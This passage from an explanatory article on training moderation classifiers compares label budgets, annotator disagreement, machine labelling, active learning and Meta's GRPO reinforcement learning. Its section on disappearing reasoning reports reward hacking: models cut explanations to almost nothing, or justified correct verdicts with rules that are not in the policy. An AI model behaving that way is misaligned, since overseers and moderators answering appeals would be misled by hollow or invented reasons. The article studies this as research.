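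Individual scores changed more in the rerun than the crossovers did. On financial news, DeBERTa's score with 100 labels fell from 64.3 to 51.0. On CLINC150, its score with 1,000 labels rose from 51.5 to 77.4, probably because the rerun also allowed longer training. The original schedule seems to have stopped too early on the tasks with many classes, so a team that gets poor results from 1,000 labels should try training for longer before paying for more labels.

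A platform also needs labelled comments for testing, and even HateXplain's 1,924 test posts left an interval five points wide. It needs these test labels whether or not it trains a model. Bucher and Martini (2024) point out in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* that anyone who uses a prompted model professionally needs labels to check it.

### From two hundred labels to tens of thousands

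Bucher and Martini also gave an older, lower estimate, recommending 200 to 500 labels. They trained the encoder RoBERTa on 50 to 1,000 examples from each of four political tasks, such as detecting anger in German speeches and Facebook posts. Its scores rose quickly and began to flatten after about 200 labels.

Their test sets probably made the curves look flatter than they were. Each contained 200 texts, so an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about four points either way. On HateXplain, DeBERTa gained two points each time the number of labels doubled. A gain that small would be hard to see with 200 test texts, but the gains after the first 250 labels added up to ten points.

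The prompted models in that study performed poorly, partly because of their prompts. One task was to judge whether tweets supported Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, but the prompt never mentioned Kavanaugh or the nomination. On the anger task, a yes-or-no question, GPT-3.5 was 15% accurate. Reversing its answers would have given 85%, close to the trained models' 87% to 89%, so the labels may well have been swapped somewhere. These prompts affect the study's large gaps between training and prompting, but not its learning curves.

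*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared methods on 32 datasets covering four tasks in eight languages. None of the tasks was moderation. On tweet sentiment, prompted GPT-4 beat a simple classifier trained on about 1,800 labels. On the other three tasks, which had between 6 and 60 categories, classifiers trained on all the labels beat GPT-4. An encoder trained on just ten examples per category, or 60 to 600 labels in total, also beat GPT-4 on two of these tasks and matched it on the third.

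GPT-4 fell further behind as the number of categories grew, whereas Jev was hardest to beat on the tasks with the most categories. The difference probably comes from the set-up. GPT-4 had to choose among all 60 kinds of request, while Jev chose among about 20 options with descriptions. GPT-4 was also an older model, from 2023. Having many categories makes the task harder for both methods, but these experiments don't show which one it affects more.

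The highest figure, tens of thousands of high-quality labels, comes from OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which accompanies a model for applying written policies. The report says that classifiers trained on that many labels can still outperform the model. OpenAI does not say that 5,000 labels would have been too few, so the figure is not an estimate of the minimum needed to outperform the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model to developers who lack enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk, but it doesn't specify how many samples are enough.

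### Why the estimates differ a hundredfold

The strength of the prompted model can account for much of the range in crossover points. If a better prompt had raised Jev's score on HateXplain from 51.4 to 60, DeBERTa would have needed about 250 labels to match it. It would have needed about 1,000 labels to match a score of 65 and nearly 5,000 to match 69, and even all 15,330 would not have been enough to match 71. The number of labels needed changes more than sixtyfold with the same dataset and encoder. A crossover point therefore goes out of date when a better model or prompt appears.

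The second cause is how far the labels differ from what the model classifies as harmful without training. On HateXplain, the three decision models gave "hate speech" an average probability of between 44% and 58%, while the annotators used that label for 31% of the posts. Even a small sample of labels provides information about this difference that the prompt lacked. Classifying questions by type, as in TREC-6, depends much less on local judgement. Jev scored 92.2 on TREC-6 without training, and DeBERTa needed 1,000 to 2,500 labels to beat it, compared with 100 to 250 on HateXplain.

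When violations are rarer, moderators have to label more comments to find enough examples. A sample of 250 HateXplain posts contains about 77 labelled as hate speech. If 1% of the neighbourhood forum's comments were violations, moderators would have to label about 7,700 random comments to find 77. They can label fewer by first using keywords or a prompted model to pick out likely violations, but the sample will then contain few violations of the kinds that the keywords or model miss.

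Complex policies need more examples because each part needs its own. A budget of 2,500 labels gives 833 per class in a task with three classes, but only 17 per class in CLINC150, which has 150 classes. Moderation can have the same problem even if the final decision is yes or no. Facebook's hate-speech policy has 41 rules, so 80 examples of violations of each rule would total 3,280, not counting permitted posts. A classifier might need fewer if the rules are similar, such as rules against slurs for different groups.

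A few hundred labels may be enough if the policy is a single well-defined rule, violations are common, and a prompted model clearly misjudges the community's standards. A broad policy with rare violations could need the tens of thousands of labels that OpenAI mentions if a prompted model already performs well.

### When annotators disagree

The scores on these curves measure agreement with human labels, so disagreement among the humans limits how high a curve can go. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement on German TikTok comments under political parties' videos. Six crowd workers were asked to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy, and their agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha. They disagreed more about whether a comment was hostile than about whether it referred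 to immigration.

A domain expert then relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3%. A classifier that copied the expert perfectly would score 88.3% on those comments against the crowd's labels, and one that learned the crowd's habits, including its mistakes, could score higher. When two models score close to the rate at which people agree, the test can't show which one applies the policy better.

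Disputed labels may limit how well models can score on HateXplain. Iqbal and colleagues found no published result on its test set above 69.9, and their own DeBERTa reached 70.3 with all the training data. More labels of the same quality would probably add little, though some of the remaining errors may come from difficult texts rather than disputed labels.

Disagreement in the training labels has a different effect, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose that 60% of comments containing a certain nickname are violations, against 20% of other comments. If annotators get a random fifth of all labels wrong, the two shares become 56% and 32%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24. In general, an error rate of ε shrinks the gap by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Since chance variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels, the forum needs roughly

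1 / (1 − 2ε)²

times as many labels to detect the pattern equally well. That is about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%.

The same formula helps in choosing between one vote on many comments and several votes on fewer. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The forum would then need 1.6 times the noise-free number of comments instead of 2.8 times, but it would pay for three votes on each, so single votes on more comments are the better buy for training. Test labels need more care, since every wrong one makes a correct decision count as an error. Hakimi and colleagues divided their budget this way, with one vote on each of 3,800 training comments and three or six votes on each of 1,200 comments for validation and testing. *Building better AI benchmarks*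 (Korn and Welty, 2026) offers a framework for balancing the number of test items against the number of raters for each.

None of this helps with mistakes that annotators share. If every moderator overlooks insinuations like the bicycle comment, a larger training set will only make the model label them acceptable with more confidence. Conflicting guidelines also cause errors that don't cancel out. If half the training data comes from annotators who count contempt for all men as hate and half from annotators who don't, the model can do no better than give a sentence expressing that contempt a probability near 0.5. It can learn both standards only if its input includes the guideline or the name of the dataset.

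Clearer questions can improve labels with almost no extra work. In a pilot for the TikTok study, annotators made a single overall judgement, and their agreement was only 0.175 on a comparable scale. Hakimi and colleagues then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to the 0.43 to 0.49 given above. The pilot used different comments, so splitting the judgement may not explain the whole rise, but it also let the researchers see which question caused each disagreement.

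### Labels written by a language model

A platform can also have a language model label its training data. Hakimi and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to pick out about 26,000 comments on immigration from a set of 278,000, then had GPT-5.2 answer the two questions for each one. They trained four kinds of encoder on either GPT-5.2's labels or the crowd's, and tested them all against the crowd's majority votes.

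| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 3,800 | $316 |
| GPT-5.2, same comments | 3,800 | $4.10 |
| GPT-5.2, whole collection | 24,774 | $28 |

Encoders trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better than those trained on the crowd's, at about a tenth of the cost, including $6 for filtering. They had more than six times as many labels, so the comparison shows that GPT-5.2's labels are better value for money, not that each one is better than a human label. The evidence for Qwen3.5 122B, an open model that labelled the same comments, is less clear. The paper's abstract reports an advantage over human labels, but its introduction says that Qwen only matched them.

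Only the two-question labels led to better encoders than the crowd's labels. GPT-5.2 called 22% of the comments hostile when it answered the two questions, compared with 30% when it had to make a single overall judgement. The other labelling set-ups flagged too many comments about border control and competition for jobs and money. The crowd's majority called 21.7% of the test comments hostile, but the researchers had deliberately included extra comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged with the single question, so the crowd was probably somewhat more lenient than GPT-5.2.

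An encoder trained on a model's labels also learns that model's standard of harm. In the experiment at Tencent, the small model outperformed GPT-4, which had labelled its training data, only when the researchers used human labels to filter out GPT-4's mistakes. On a dataset like HateXplain, where models that haven't been fine-tuned misjudge the annotators' standard, thousands of machine labels would mostly reproduce the wrong standard. Machine labels are more useful when a prompted model already matches the moderators' decisions but costs too much to run on every comment.

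People are still needed to check whether a language model's labels are good enough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a platform that uses a language model to estimate how common violations are. Experts review the model's prompts, and the platform continually compares the model's answers with expert labels. Labelling with the model was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review, with decisions of similar quality. The platform used these labels to measure violations, not to train a model, but the same checks would suit a training set.

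### Texts written by a language model

When violations are rare, a model can also write examples, not just label them. The forum could ask for 500 veiled accusations against the new families and 500 similar but harmless remarks. Each text would already have a label, because its prompt specifies the class.

Vajjala and Shimangaud tested this method on their four tasks, with equal numbers of texts from GPT-4 and two small open models. Classifiers trained only on invented texts matched or beat the small open models' zero-shot answers on three tasks, and beat GPT-4 on one. Combining texts from all three models worked better than using texts from any one of them, perhaps because the combined texts were more varied or because there were three times as many. Human-labelled texts generally gave the best results.

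Moderation is a harder test of this method than sorting requests to a digital assistant. Models may refuse to write abuse, and the abuse they do write may have fewer misspellings and local references than real posts. The invented violations also depend on how the model interprets the rule. If it doesn't classify the remark about bicycles as an insult, it is unlikely to write anything similar.

Two newer projects therefore concentrate on borderline cases. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), at Google, study ads that become offensive only next to a particular search query. Such pairs are very rare, so they expand a small set of known cases into many borderline ones. A large model labels these to train a smaller one. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), which also covers images, uses disagreement as a sign that an example is near the edge of a policy, and sends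 a small share of the examples to stronger review. In one sample, human experts also disagreed more often about the selected cases. This suggests that the method finds difficult examples, but they improve a classifier only if someone can label them consistently.

### Choosing which comments experts label

If expert time is scarce, it matters which comments the experts label. A random sample will mostly be obvious cases, such as thanks for a lost-cat notice, that the model already classifies correctly. In active learning, the current model picks the comments whose labels should help it most, often those it gives a probability of being harmful near 0.5. An expert labels them, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats. Pairs of very similar comments that the model has labelled differently are also useful to check, since at least one of the two labels may be wrong.

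Google Research applied this idea to ad safety. It compared training on about 100,000 crowd labels with training on 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds for cases near the boundary where the model struggled. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts 55% to 65% more closely after training on the small expert set. For systems in use, Google Research reports needing up to 10,000 times fewer labels, with equal or better quality.

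The experiment used about 220 to 400 times fewer labels, so the figure of 10,000 describes the most extreme production case. The experiment also replaced crowd workers with experts and, at the same time, replaced the original sample with difficult cases. Better labels alone might have produced much of the gain, and only a test with expert labels on random ads could separate the two effects.

Hakimi and colleagues ran a cleaner test of selection, in which none of four methods consistently beat random choice with either human or machine labels. Their encoders started with 30 labelled comments and gained 50 more in each of ten rounds. Two of the methods picked the comments the encoder was least certain about, and the other two picked a varied set.

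The composition of the two collections probably explains much of the disagreement. Fewer than 1% of Google's ads were clickbait, so random selection would have wasted nearly all the experts' time. The TikTok comments had been filtered for immigration, and about a fifth were hostile, so a random sample was already informative. Label quality may have mattered too, because choosing hard cases makes more sense when experts can settle them. People often disagree about uncertain comments, and each human label available for selection was a single crowd worker's vote.

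### The cost of expert labels

Crowd workers in the TikTok study earned £9 an hour, which brought the cost to about 8 cents per comment, including the platform's fee. Expert labels at Meta take longer and cost far more. According to Liu and colleagues, they often go through several rounds of review, feedback and correction, each of which adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes Meta months and raises the cost of human labelling at least tenfold.

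On HateXplain, increasing the number of labels from 500 to 5,000 raised DeBERTa's score from 62.5 to 69.1. Whether that gain justifies months of expert work depends on how many comments the model will classify and how long the labels will remain valid before the policy changes.

The forum can decide how many comments to label as it goes. It can label 200 for testing and another 200 for training, compare the trained model with the forum's best prompt, and then double the training set. If doubling raises the score by several points, more labels are probably worth collecting. If it adds almost nothing, the moderators could relabel the comments they disagreed on or rewrite the guideline that confused them. They could also try reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report that with a few hundred examples it often matched supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

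## Reinforcement learning from a few hundred labels

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give an answer that someone has supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a labelled comment, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The software uses the label only to check the verdict in each answer, so nobody has to write a correct explanation of why the bicycle comment is a violation. It can also use one label to score many answers, so the method might need fewer labels.

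### Four answers to one comment

Meta's researchers used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each comment, the model writes a group of answers, each with some reasoning followed by a verdict. If answer i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

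Suppose the model writes four answers about the bicycle comment, which the moderators removed. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0:

| Reasoning | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remark implies that the new families steal | Violation | 1 | +1.73 |
| The comment contains no slur | Permitted | 0 | −0.58 |
| The writer is giving advice about theft | Permitted | 0 | −0.58 |
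| The comment names no nationality | Permitted | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.43, or 1.73. Training raises the probability of the words in that answer, including its reasoning, and lowers the probability of the other three. The program limits the size of each update by comparing each answer's probability before and after the change. Many versions also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, but Liu and colleagues got better results without that penalty.

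If all four verdicts were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the comment. The method therefore works only if the model already reaches the right verdict some of the time.

One of Meta's experiments suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent. A fine-tuned model was right 72% of the time with a single answer and 77% of the time with a majority vote over 32 answers. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 82% and 83%. Voting alone had achieved half of the ten-point gain from reinforcement learning, but it required 32 answers for every item.

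### Meta's three tasks

The December 2025 study used three classification tasks from Meta's products. The prompts contained policy steps to work through, the content under review, and details such as the account's name, country and follower count. Some of the content included images, so the main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model that reads text and images.

Liu and colleagues trained this model with reinforcement learning on 661 examples for the first task, 836 for the second and 200 for the third. It often matched or beat the same model after supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples.

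Liu and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. This usually raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points when the fine-tuning had used thousands of examples, and by less when it had used tens of thousands. They think that heavy supervised training makes the model stick to the patterns it has learned, so it tries fewer alternative answers. A simpler explanation is that the better-trained model had fewer mistakes left to correct, and both could be true.

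### When the reasoning disappears

When the reward depended mainly on the final label, the model's explanations shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some contained almost no reasoning before the "True" or "False". A correct label gets the same reward with or without a careful argument, so this reward gives the model no reason to keep its explanations detailed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

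Shorter answers take less compute to produce, but Liu and colleagues found that accuracy soon stopped improving under this reward. The drop in length also made the explanations look more reliable than they were. Their measured rate of factual errors fell, but largely because they made fewer claims.

Starting with supervised fine-tuning kept the explanations in order, but the model justified correct labels with plausible reasons that had no basis in the policy. A moderator who relied on such an explanation to answer an appeal could defend a correct removal with an invented rule.

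The repair was to reward more than the label. The researchers combined four rewards with equal weights:

R = ¼ × (accuracy + format + length + rubric)

The format reward checks that the answer has the required structure, and the length reward favours explanations within a target range. The rubric reward measures whether the reasoning follows the policy and applies its criteria correctly. Another language model or human annotators can judge this.

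Suppose the model now gives the right verdict on the bicycle comment in all four answers, but two explain the insinuation and two give only the verdict. With the accuracy reward alone, every advantage would be zero. With all four rewards, the two answers with explanations might earn 1 each and the other two 0.5 each. Their advantages would then be +1 and −1, so training would favour the answers with explanations.

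The extra rewards improved F1 on the first task for both models tested:

| Rewards | Qwen3 8B, F1 (interval) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, F1 (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41 to 0.58) | 0.47 (0.40 to 0.55) |
| The same, plus length | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 0.54 (0.44 to 0.63) |
| The same, plus length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.71) | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.70) |

The intervals are wide and overlap, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the gain is probably real because both models improved by 12 or 13 points. For Qwen3, the rubric accounted for the whole gain. The length reward kept the model writing but didn't by itself improve its verdicts.

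### Choosing examples by disagreement

Since a comment teaches the model nothing when all its answers earn the same reward, some examples are worth more than others. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3 8B answer each of 677 examples six times before training. They sorted the examples by whether the six verdicts were all correct, all wrong or mixed, then trained the model on different subsets:

| Training examples | Number | F1 | PR-AUC |
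|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mixed and always correct | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Always correct only | 540 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mixed only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The paper gives 566 as the number of examples that were always correct, but its other counts imply 540, which is also the number that the trade publication PPC Land reports.

The 61 mixed examples did as well as the full set, and the 540 easy ones did clearly worse. Removing only the 76 examples the model always got wrong lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86, a difference small enough to be chance. This doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that removing those examples consistently improved performance. The experiment did not compare the 61 mixed examples with 61 picked at random.

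Selecting comments by disagreement has a larger practical advantage than the label count suggests, because the software needs labels to tell whether a unanimous verdict is right but not to find mixed verdicts. The forum could therefore use disagreement for active learning, asking its moderators to label only the comments on which a model's answers differed.

Other developers use similar filters. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for text, images, video and audio, keeps an example for reinforcement learning only if some of the sampled verdicts are right and others are wrong. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also drops examples that are too easy or too hard. In its test on predicting hospital readmissions, the reinforcement learning stage raised macro-F1 from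 0.620 to 0.652.

*BLM-Guard* (2026), on moderating video ads, takes the opposite approach and collects examples that the model got wrong in all four attempts. The model can still learn from these because BLM-Guard also rewards answers for their format and for following principles, so two wrong answers can earn different rewards. If the reward depended only on the label, examples that the model kept failing would be wasted. A model that fails four times may also succeed once in a larger group of attempts.

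### Does it need 100 times fewer labels?

Liu and colleagues say reinforcement learning needs 10 to 100 times fewer labels than supervised fine-tuning. The higher figure comes from training on 61 selected examples, which they say worked about as well as supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset. However, the selection experiment used Qwen3 8B, while the main comparison with supervised fine-tuning used Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Also, with all four rewards, Qwen3 8B has an F1 on the first task of 0.61 in the rewards experiment but 0.87 in the selection experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

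The quality of the labels may partly explain why reinforcement learning needed fewer examples. It used a small, high-quality set, sampled in the same way as the data Meta treats as its standard of truth. The paper doesn't say that the tens of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning were equally good. If they were noisier or came from a different mix of content, a few hundred better examples would have had an advantage under any training method. A fairer test would also apply supervised fine-tuning to the same 661 examples.

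The label count also leaves out the supervision that the judge model provides. If the model being trained wrote 64 answers to each of 661 examples, the judge would make 42,304 assessments in one pass through the data. Each assessment adds information about how to apply the policy, and someone has to write the rubric the judge uses. Supervised fine-tuning can use another model's help too, as when the small model at Tencent learned from GPT-4's written reasons. Comparing reinforcement learning plus a judge with supervised training on bare labels therefore mixes the effects of the method and the extra supervision.

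Results also depended heavily on the training settings. On the first task, recall at 90% precision was 0.18 with 128 samples per weight update, 0.81 with 1,024 and 0.85 with 2,048. A team that copied the method with too few samples per update might conclude that it doesn't work. The score on the first task also rose from 0.17 with eight answers per example to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On the second task, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.64 over the same range.

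These settings take a lot of computing. In another experiment, performance rose sharply when training reached 2.4 billion tokens and levelled off from 4.8 billion. The best speed that Liu and colleagues measured on their own data was 4,600 tokens per second on each processor. At that speed, one processor would take about 145 hours to get through 2.4 billion tokens, not counting the judge. The platform is therefore replacing some of its labelling costs with computing costs, though the computing may still be cheaper than months of expert labelling.

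Nobody outside Meta can check the main result directly, because the tasks are unnamed and the data is private. The three tasks may also suit the method unusually well. In the selection experiment, before any training, Qwen3 8B gave the right verdict in all six attempts on about 80% of the examples, so reinforcement learning could concentrate on the rest. On a task where the model rarely finds the right answer, there would be fewer correct answers to reward.

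### Later tests

In 2026, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, tested GRPO on two public datasets of memes. Hateful Memes has 8,500 training examples in two classes, and ArMeme has 4,007 Arabic examples in four classes, including propaganda. All the models in the table are versions of Qwen3-VL 8B:

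| Training | Hateful Memes, macro-F1 | ArMeme, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on labels and explanations | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Supervised, with finer labels and written reasoning added | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| The same, with a reward for reasoning length | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Supervised, with a classification head | 0.77 | 0.59 |

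Reinforcement learning alone did no better than the simplest supervised training on Hateful Memes, and did much worse on ArMeme. This shows that skipping supervised training can fail badly, but it doesn't refute Meta's claim about training with a few hundred labels, because every method here had thousands. On ArMeme, the model trained only by reinforcement learning had an accuracy of 71% but a macro-F1 of 0.33, which suggests that it rarely predicted the two rarest classes. Those classes made up only about a tenth of the data, so a model could earn most of the label reward without predicting them. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by giving rare labels more weight in the reward.

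Kmainasi and colleagues also found that the reasoning got shorter, especially on ArMeme, and that a reward for length again helped. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training improved both scores. However, an ordinary classification head scored almost as high as the best version on ArMeme and three points lower on Hateful Memes. A platform that doesn't need explanations would gain little from the more complicated procedure. Most of these results come from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

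The same study also tried selecting memes by disagreement without human labels. For each task, the researchers picked 2,000 unlabelled memes on which the trained model's answers differed, and rewarded answers that matched the majority. Macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.612 on ArMeme but fell from 0.80 to 0.79 on Hateful Memes, where recall of hateful memes dropped from 73% to 64%. The majority vote reinforced the model's existing tendency to call memes harmless. Disagreement can help identify which examples need a label, but using the model's own majority vote as that label is risky.

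A later study from Meta found that reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning when labels were plentiful but noisy. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, trained models to spot ads that misrepresent the page they link to. They used about 120,000 examples, most of them labelled by a larger model, and tested on about 2,000 that experts had corrected:

| Method | F1, legitimate ads | F1, misleading ads |
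|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 64.1 | 91.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.3 | 92.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 76.2 | 91.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 90.7 |

The reward here depended only on the final label, a design that Liu and colleagues had found inadequate. Ahmed and colleagues also expected label noise to hurt reinforcement learning in particular. If an ad is mislabelled, GRPO rewards answers that reach the wrong verdict, along with whatever reasoning led to it. The result is a warning against using the method with cheap labels, but the study didn't test a small set of expert labels.

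With reliable labels, reinforcement learning can outperform fine-tuning on the same examples. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers in an artificial counting task, where software can check every answer exactly. GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher with the same prompts and checker. Ahmed and colleagues found the reverse for ads. Noisy labels could explain the difference, but so could the task or the settings. *Learning from Less* (2026), which studies small training sets outside moderation, reports a fivefold gain in sample efficiency for a model with 4 billion parameters but cautions that the gain may not carry over to larger models.

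No published study appears to have used public moderation data to repeat Meta's comparison of a few hundred labels with tens of thousands. HateXplain would suit such a test because its learning curve for supervised training is already known. The DeBERTa encoder scored about 69 with 5,000 labels, so a model trained by reinforcement learning would have to match that score with 500 to show that it needs a tenth as many labels.

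For a platform with 300 reliable labels and no quick way to get more, reinforcement learning is worth a trial if the prompted model already gets most cases right but is inconsistent on the rest. The trial should include an ordinary classifier trained on the same 300 labels. The classifier would take less compute to run, because it doesn't write out its reasoning for every comment. Its scores may also be easier to use with a threshold, since Liu and colleagues found that a model's probabilities tended to cluster near 0 and 1 after it had reasoned to a verdict.

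## New communities, languages and rules

Most of the scores so far come from test comments drawn from the same source as the training comments. Once the neighbourhood forum starts using its classifier, four things can change. A forum across town may borrow the classifier. The new families may start posting in their own language. Users may coin a nickname for the families, or spell a slur with digits to avoid detection. The moderators may rewrite the policy, for instance to permit sarcasm about newcomers.

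The first three changes bring unfamiliar text, which a trained classifier can still label correctly if it resembles the training data. A rewritten policy changes the correct label for familiar text. Because a fine-tuned encoder does not take the policy as input, it will give the bicycle comment the same score until someone relabels comments and retrains it. Raising the threshold instead of retraining would let this comment through, but also open insults with lower scores.

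### Datasets that the model has not seen

*From Specialization to Generalization* reports how well HIPPO, the model trained on 36 hate-speech datasets, handles datasets left out of its training. HIPPO's developers trained nine more versions, each without the training examples from one of the nine test datasets, and the average score fell from 70.3 to 56.4. Training had added about 20 points to the prompted model's 50.4, and only about 6 of those remained. On the 15 classification tasks alone, these versions averaged 58.0, about the same as prompted GPT-5 mini, so a platform with no labels of its own would have done about as well with either model.

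The average combines large gains with clear losses:

| Task | Prompt only | Trained without this dataset | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 A: is a tweet misogynistic? | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| OffensEval20 C: what kind of target? | 43.0 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| EDOS C: fine-grained types of sexism | 20.2 | 27.6 | 51.8 |
| HASOC19 A: is a post hateful or offensive? | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| HatEval19 A: hate towards immigrants or women? | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
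| HatEval19 B: aimed at an individual, and aggressive? | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| HASOC19 C: is the abuse targeted? | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| OffensEval20 B: is the offence targeted? | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| ParaDetox: rewrite a rude sentence politely | 48.0 | 46.4 | 64.8 |

On the last six tasks, training on other people's labels gave worse results than no training. Three of the six involve deciding whether abuse has a target. In HatEval19, 51% of the training examples count as targeted, a much smaller share than in the other two datasets, so a tendency learned from one dataset can easily be wrong for another.

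Many of the 36 datasets come from Twitter, so a withheld dataset often had new annotators and a new definition but came from the same platform. The loss could be larger on a site where people also write differently.

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, got more encouraging results for training. They fine-tuned eight generative models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on one hate-speech dataset at a time and tested them on four others. They also gave the models a plain yes-or-no prompt, and tried a checklist method of their own. The training sets were Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain and posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Each figure below is an average AUROC over the four datasets not used for training:

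| Model and method | Measuring Hate Speech left out of the test | HateXplain left out | Stormfront left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, plain prompt | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on the dataset left out | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B, checklist | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 24B, plain prompt | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned on the dataset left out | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
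| Mistral 24B, checklist | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| BERT encoder, fine-tuned on the dataset left out | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning beat the plain prompt in 23 of the 24 pairings of eight generative models with three training sets. The exception was Mistral 24B trained on HateXplain, which scored 0.92 on that dataset but 0.52 on HateCheck's test sentences, barely better than guessing. The fine-tuned BERT encoder did worse on unfamiliar datasets than either of these large models did with a plain prompt.

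The choice of metric probably explains much of the difference from HIPPO. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the texts, while HIPPO's macro-F1 also depends on the threshold used to classify them. The ranking a model learns from one dataset seems to carry over to others, but the threshold carries over less well. A forum that uses a classifier trained on other data should therefore label some of its own comments and choose a new threshold. The tasks also differed, since Girón and colleagues asked only whether a text was hate speech, not about its type or target.

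### A checklist in place of one question

The checklist method splits the judgement into ten yes-or-no questions. They include whether the text targets a protected group, uses a slur, dehumanises people, blames a group for society's problems or calls for violence, and whether the writer endorses the hostile message or is quoting it. A generative model receives each question in a separate prompt, with a short explanation and a few examples. A decision tree, a program that follows yes-or-no branches, then turns the ten answers into a verdict. For the bicycle comment, the forum would want a "yes" on hostility towards a group and a "no" on slurs.

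Only the tree learns from labels. If another community uses the same ten facts differently, engineers can train a new tree in moments. Moderators can also read the path that led to each decision. But a tree can't make a distinction that depends on something none of the questions covers, such as the custom about jokes in match threads.

The checklist, with trees trained on other datasets, raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 27B on HateXplain from 0.61 to 0.80. Some of the gain may come from the checklist's explanations and examples, which the plain prompt lacked, rather than from splitting the question.

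Girón and colleagues describe the checklist as more robust than fine-tuning, but this claim rests mainly on a relative score, the result on a new dataset divided by the result on the training dataset. A method that does poorly on its training dataset can look robust by this measure. With Llama 3 8B trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist had a relative score of 110% and fine-tuning had 99.5%, yet the fine-tuned model averaged 0.89 on the new datasets and the checklist 0.82. In absolute terms, fine-tuning had the higher average in 16 of the 24 comparisons. The checklist looks most useful for protecting against a failure like Mistral's, but it requires ten model calls per comment.

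### Borrowing a model from another community

On Reddit, Zhan and colleagues tested each community's fine-tuned models on the other communities. They discuss three targets in detail. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets, with the community's own best trained model for comparison:

| Target community | Own trained model | Best borrowed model | Average borrowed model | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
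| r/IAmA | 79.6 | 75 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| r/askscience | 74.5 | 65 | 58.0 | 54.1 |
| r/movies | 85.0 | 80 | 68.6 | 79.8 |

The best models borrowed from other communities matched or beat GPT-4o, but the average ones fell well behind it in r/IAmA and r/movies. Each target community had 42 candidates, one for each combination of three base models and 14 other communities. Picking the best candidate by its test score overstates its performance. With 2,000 test comments, luck alone would put the top one of 42 equally good models about two points above the average. The actual gaps were 7 to 11 points, so some models did transfer better than others, but a new community still has the harder problem of identifying them.

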